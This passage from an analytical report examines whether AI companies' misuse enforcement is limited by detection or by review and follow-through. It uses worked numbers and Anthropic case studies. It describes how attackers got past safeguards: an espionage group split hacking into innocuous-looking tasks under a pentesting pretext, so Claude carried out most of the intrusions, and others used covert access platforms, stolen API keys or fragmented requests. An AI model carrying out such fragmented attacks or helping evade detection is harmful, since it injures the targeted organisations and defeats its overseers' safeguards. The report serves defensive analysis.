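Police also leave crimes unsolved when small losses are spread across many forces. Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to take $200 from each of 5,000 people, and a third of them tell the police. If the victims are spread evenly across 500 police forces, each force receives about three reports, with losses of about $600 in total. An investigation that takes 100 hours at $50 an hour costs $5,000, so no force will start one, although the scammer has made $1 million. A national team that combined the reports would have good reason to investigate. An AI company may be able to help, because it can see that one account wrote all 5,000 messages.

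Even the task forces that handle child-abuse reports, where the law is clear and the harm is severe, have too few specialists. In February 2025, Europol announced an operation against a group that shared AI-generated sexual images of children. Police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25, with more arrests expected. The operation began with a Danish man who had allegedly made the images and sold access to them online. After catching him, police could trace his customers.

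Prosecutions have otherwise tended to succeed when the offender was close to the victim or easy to trace. In Massachusetts, James Florence pleaded guilty in 2025 to stalking a university professor who had once been his friend. He had given her personal details to chatbots, which posed as her and invited strangers to her home. In February 2025, police in Japan arrested three teenage boys suspected of using ChatGPT to help write a program that broke into Rakuten Mobile's systems and opened phone lines, which they then sold. Local police could also reach James Strahler, who was sentenced to prison in 2026, and the Florida analyst, who received probation that year.

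Successful cases like these can't show how often AI-enabled crime goes unpunished, and no country appears to publish a clearance rate for it. Police may record the amount and the bank involved in a fraud, but the victim rarely knows whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. Denver had similar trouble identifying non-fatal shootings until analysts searched its assault records.

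## How to tell whether detection or follow-through is the limit

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from cases that somebody noticed. OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge chats, Boston detectives knew about the shootings they failed to solve, and FinCEN counts only the transactions that banks report. Such cases can show that people fail to act on warnings, but not how much misuse never produces a warning.

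### The case that most misuse goes unseen

In the base-rate example, a detector caught 900 of 1,000 misusing accounts. A real company could learn about the 900 by reviewing its flags, but it would have to guess how many it missed. If there were 9,000 misusers and the detector still caught 900, the review queue would look the same, but the detector's recall would be 10% instead of 90%. Even if the company acted on every correct flag, 8,100 misusers would continue.

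Misuse can go undetected in several ways. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, their requests don't reach any company. Some AI services keep no logs, which a hospital or law firm may want for good reasons. Software can still block a request as it arrives, but no reviewer can read it later or compare it with the customer's earlier requests. A user can also split harmful work into requests that each look harmless.

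In some fields, even the full text of a conversation doesn't show whether the user is misusing the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its biological safety classifier to let most of this work through, and it did, because the same work can lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has checked.

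Detection can also come too late. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these profiles chatted with at least 25,000 people. Another user drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour, so reviewing flags the next day would be too late to stop a task like this.

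Outsiders sometimes notice misuse that a company has missed. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from a tip by All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. The operator had been using Claude to produce daily material for a radio station. Nobody knows how many similar operations have gone unreported.

Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it limited or ended their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives total revenue for the period as $33.2 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic warned that the estimate could change as it uncovers activity it had not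 detected.

That large sum does not show that detection was the problem. Anthropic did not separate what these customers paid before it first flagged them from what they paid while a flag waited for review. It also did not identify the customers, and its commercial terms cover much more than dangerous use.

The argument about unseen misuse is strong, but it is not always a reason for AI companies to build better detectors. When a person misusing AI runs an open-weight model privately, the first warning has to come from someone outside the AI company, such as a bank, a victim or the security team of the company under attack.

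### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the delay was probably in detection. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to break into computer networks. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful.

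The attackers built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude as routine work. They claimed to be testing an organisation's defences for a security firm. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and Claude did not see the larger plan. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and Anthropic estimated that people had to make only four to six critical decisions in each attack.

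| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Attack begins | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic detects it | Mid-September 2025 |
| Anthropic investigates and bans accounts as it finds them | The next ten days |
| Anthropic publishes its account | 13 November 2025 |

Anthropic wrote that the sustained nature of the attack "eventually" triggered detection, after the group had had time to launch its campaign. The company then began investigating immediately, so the case apparently did not wait in a queue. More reviewers could have helped earlier only if the accounts had already been flagged and nobody had read the flags, and Anthropic did not say whether this had happened. Without a start date, outsiders cannot tell whether the group went unnoticed for days or months.

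Anthropic responded mostly by working on detection. It improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to spot autonomous attacks early. Speed was one possible clue, since at its peak the group's system made thousands of requests, often several per second. But legitimate software can send requests that fast too, so a detector that relied on speed alone would flag many ordinary customers.

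The ten days after detection also mattered. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database. At the slower end, both steps took ten hours in total, so an account that Anthropic identified only on the tenth day could have completed them 24 times. Banning accounts as investigators found them, instead of waiting until the investigation was complete, reduced this risk.

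### Cases from 2026

A biological case from May 2026 went wrong at a later stage. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project at a military research institute. The project would alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. The classifier had apparently blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

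Anthropic banned the accounts that month, worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic, and informed the authorities and other AI developers. Anthropic reports that the platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through partner services that kept no logs. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped to edit its written results. (Anthropic does not allege that the scientists in these cases intended harm.)

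The flag was correct and the bans were quick, so the weak point was keeping the operator out. To do that, Anthropic had to recognise each new account the operator opened, which is also a detection problem. A better detector could therefore have helped after the bans, even though the original one had worked.

Stolen access creates a different delay. An API key is a code that lets a program use an AI service at the key owner's expense. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took API keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An unrelated hacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political groups and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

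In both cases, the misuse looked like a paying customer's activity. Anthropic did not disclose when its systems first flagged the keys, so some of those weeks may have come after a flag. Even a quick review would have come too late to prevent some of the damage, because one of the ShinyHunters break-ins went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

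Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and cautions that they are not typical. Its larger analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 has a similar weakness, because it includes only people Anthropic had caught.

### Comparing the gain from each stage

The *binding constraint* is the stage where added capacity would increase enforcement the most. A company can look for it by estimating what an improvement at each stage would add.

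Suppose the 100,890 flags in the base-rate example, of which 900 are correct, arrive every day. If staff review 2,000 of them, chosen at random, they find about 18 real cases (2,000 × 900 / 100,890).

| Change | Real cases found per day |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Raise recall from 90% to 99% | 20 |
| Double the number of reviewers | 36 |
| Cut false flags tenfold | 165 |

Raising recall adds 90 real cases to each day's flags, but reviewers open only 2% of the flags, so they reach about two of those cases. Cutting the false flags to about 10,000 removes most of the innocent accounts that take up their time. The company has 50 reviewers, and each flag takes 12 minutes to review. To find 165 cases a day by hiring alone, it would need about 460 reviewers.

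A stricter detector usually misses some real cases that a looser one would flag. If the company missed a third of the 900 real cases when it cut false flags tenfold, reviewers would still find about 113 a day, but nobody would review the 300 it no longer flagged. That could be a bad trade if those cases included the most dangerous users.

The limit also changes as a company improves. If it cut false flags a hundredfold, only about 1,900 flags would arrive each day, and staff would find all 900 real cases among them. Hiring more reviewers would then uncover no more cases, but raising recall to 99% would add 90 a day. The company would then have good reason to worry mainly about the misuse it was not detecting.

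Reviewers can also find more cases by starting with the most suspicious flags. If the 2,000 highest-scoring flags contain 300 of the 900 real cases, the same staff finds 300 a day instead of 18. Doubling the staff then helps less in proportion, because the next 2,000 flags are less suspicious. If those contain 100 real cases, twice as many reviewers find only a third more. Raising recall may add almost nothing, since cases the detector barely catches will probably score low and stay at the bottom of the queue.

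Ranking, like cutting false flags, depends on *discrimination*, the detector's ability to tell real misuse from innocent activity, even though managers may think of ranking as a change to triage. The largest gains in this example therefore come from better detection, which does not fit the view that AI companies already know enough and simply fail to act.

How much a better detector helps depends on how many of the current flags are wrong. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags for child abuse images, so a perfect detector could raise the number of real cases found per review by only 39%. If many such flags were waiting for review, doubling the number of reviewers would help more.

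A bottleneck at a later stage could also cancel most of these gains. If investigators can complete only 15 cases a day, finding 165 instead of 18 would just let them choose the most serious ones.

### Measurements that would settle the question

The rival claim is about accounts that nobody flagged, so the obvious test is to check a random sample of them. This takes a lot of work when misuse is rare. In the example, 100 misusers remain among 9.9 million unflagged accounts. Reading 10,000 of those accounts at 12 minutes each would take one person about a year and would probably find no misusers. Finding none would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 unflagged accounts belong to misusers. There could still be nearly 3,000 misusers among them, so recall could be as low as 23%.

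A company would learn more from the same effort by concentrating on accounts that scored just below the flagging threshold. It could also create test accounts that imitate known offenders. If its detector flagged 60 of 100 test accounts, its recall for that kind of misuse would be about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. Using test accounts is much cheaper than reviewing real ones and doesn't expose anyone's private chats, but testers can imitate only the kinds of misuse they have thought of.

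Outside tips provide another check. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as starting points for investigations. If outsiders reported 50 real misusers and the company's systems had already flagged 30 of them, that would also suggest 60% recall. The estimate would be too high if outsiders and detectors tend to catch the same careless offenders.

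Anthropic did something close to an audit when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like this can uncover cases that the usual flags miss. But Anthropic chose where to look, so the result doesn't measure how common misuse is among its other users.

Sampling the flags that nobody reviewed would show whether a company needs more reviewers. In the example, the sample would suggest that about 880 real cases go unread each day.

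For each confirmed case, the company should also record the dates of the first harmful request, the first flag, the first human review, the decision, and the ban or referral. If it keeps logs, it can work out the date of the first harmful request afterwards. In the espionage case, the company could then have given a number of days instead of saying "eventually". It should publish the slowest cases as well as the average, since a few long delays may cause most of the harm.

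| Measurement | Sign of weak detection | Sign of a weak later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of unflagged accounts | Many are misusing the service | Almost none are |
| Sample of unreviewed flags | Almost none are correct | Many are correct |
| Time at each stage | Most passes before the first flag | Most passes after it |
| Return rate after bans | New accounts go unnoticed for weeks | The company notices them but acts slowly |
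| Results of referrals | Police find that most people were harmless | Police confirm the danger but lack time to act |

These signs can appear together, and some have innocent explanations. For example, a queue that puts the flags most likely to be correct first will also leave few correct flags unreviewed. A return rate counts only the returning users the company recognises, so the true rate may be higher.

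An experiment would give a more direct answer. Each month, a company could randomly choose some of its flags for extra review, as the American burglary study did with DNA samples, and compare how many confirmed cases and lasting bans came from those flags and how many came from the rest. Following the cases to the end would also show whether investigators and police could handle the extra work.

### What companies publish and what outsiders could obtain

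None of these five measurements appears on Anthropic's or OpenAI's main transparency page. Anthropic publishes its bans, appeals and reversals, and how it found the material in its child-safety reports. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 (about 84%) came from matching files with known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Outsiders cannot tell how many new images the classifier missed.

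OpenAI publishes how often governments ask for its users' data. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. If it also published how many of these requests followed its own referrals to police, outsiders could roughly estimate how often police pursued those referrals. OpenAI should already have the records to work this out.

OpenAI's promised safety report may fill some of the gaps, since it is supposed to cover how well the company's safeguards work. But as Rijo notes, OpenAI has promised only "meaningful findings" and will decide what is meaningful. It has not committed to publishing how many chats ChatGPT ends automatically or how often its age-estimation system is wrong.

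Companies can disclose more revealing figures when the law requires it than they do in voluntary reports. Anthropic disclosed its revenue from rule-breaking customers in the filing for its share sale, where a company can be liable for leaving out facts that matter to investors. Lawsuits can reveal even more, as they did with the Tumbler Ridge chats, but usually about one case at a time and long after the harm.

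EU law lets the European Commission demand internal data from very large online services, require them to explain their algorithms, and inspect their offices. ChatGPT's search service is now one of these services, so the Commission could ask OpenAI for review times and the size of its backlog, at least for the parts of ChatGPT that the law covers. Approved researchers can also apply for data. The services' yearly auditors could draw their own sample of unreviewed flags, and would learn more from it than from a written description of the review process.

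An auditor with access to a company's systems could make most of the measurements in the table. Test accounts would be especially useful, as long as the company did not warn its reviewers. But an auditor cannot sample conversations that a service never stored, and only the police can say what happened to a referral. Even they may not know. Similarly, few American agencies record how they use the currency reports that banks file.
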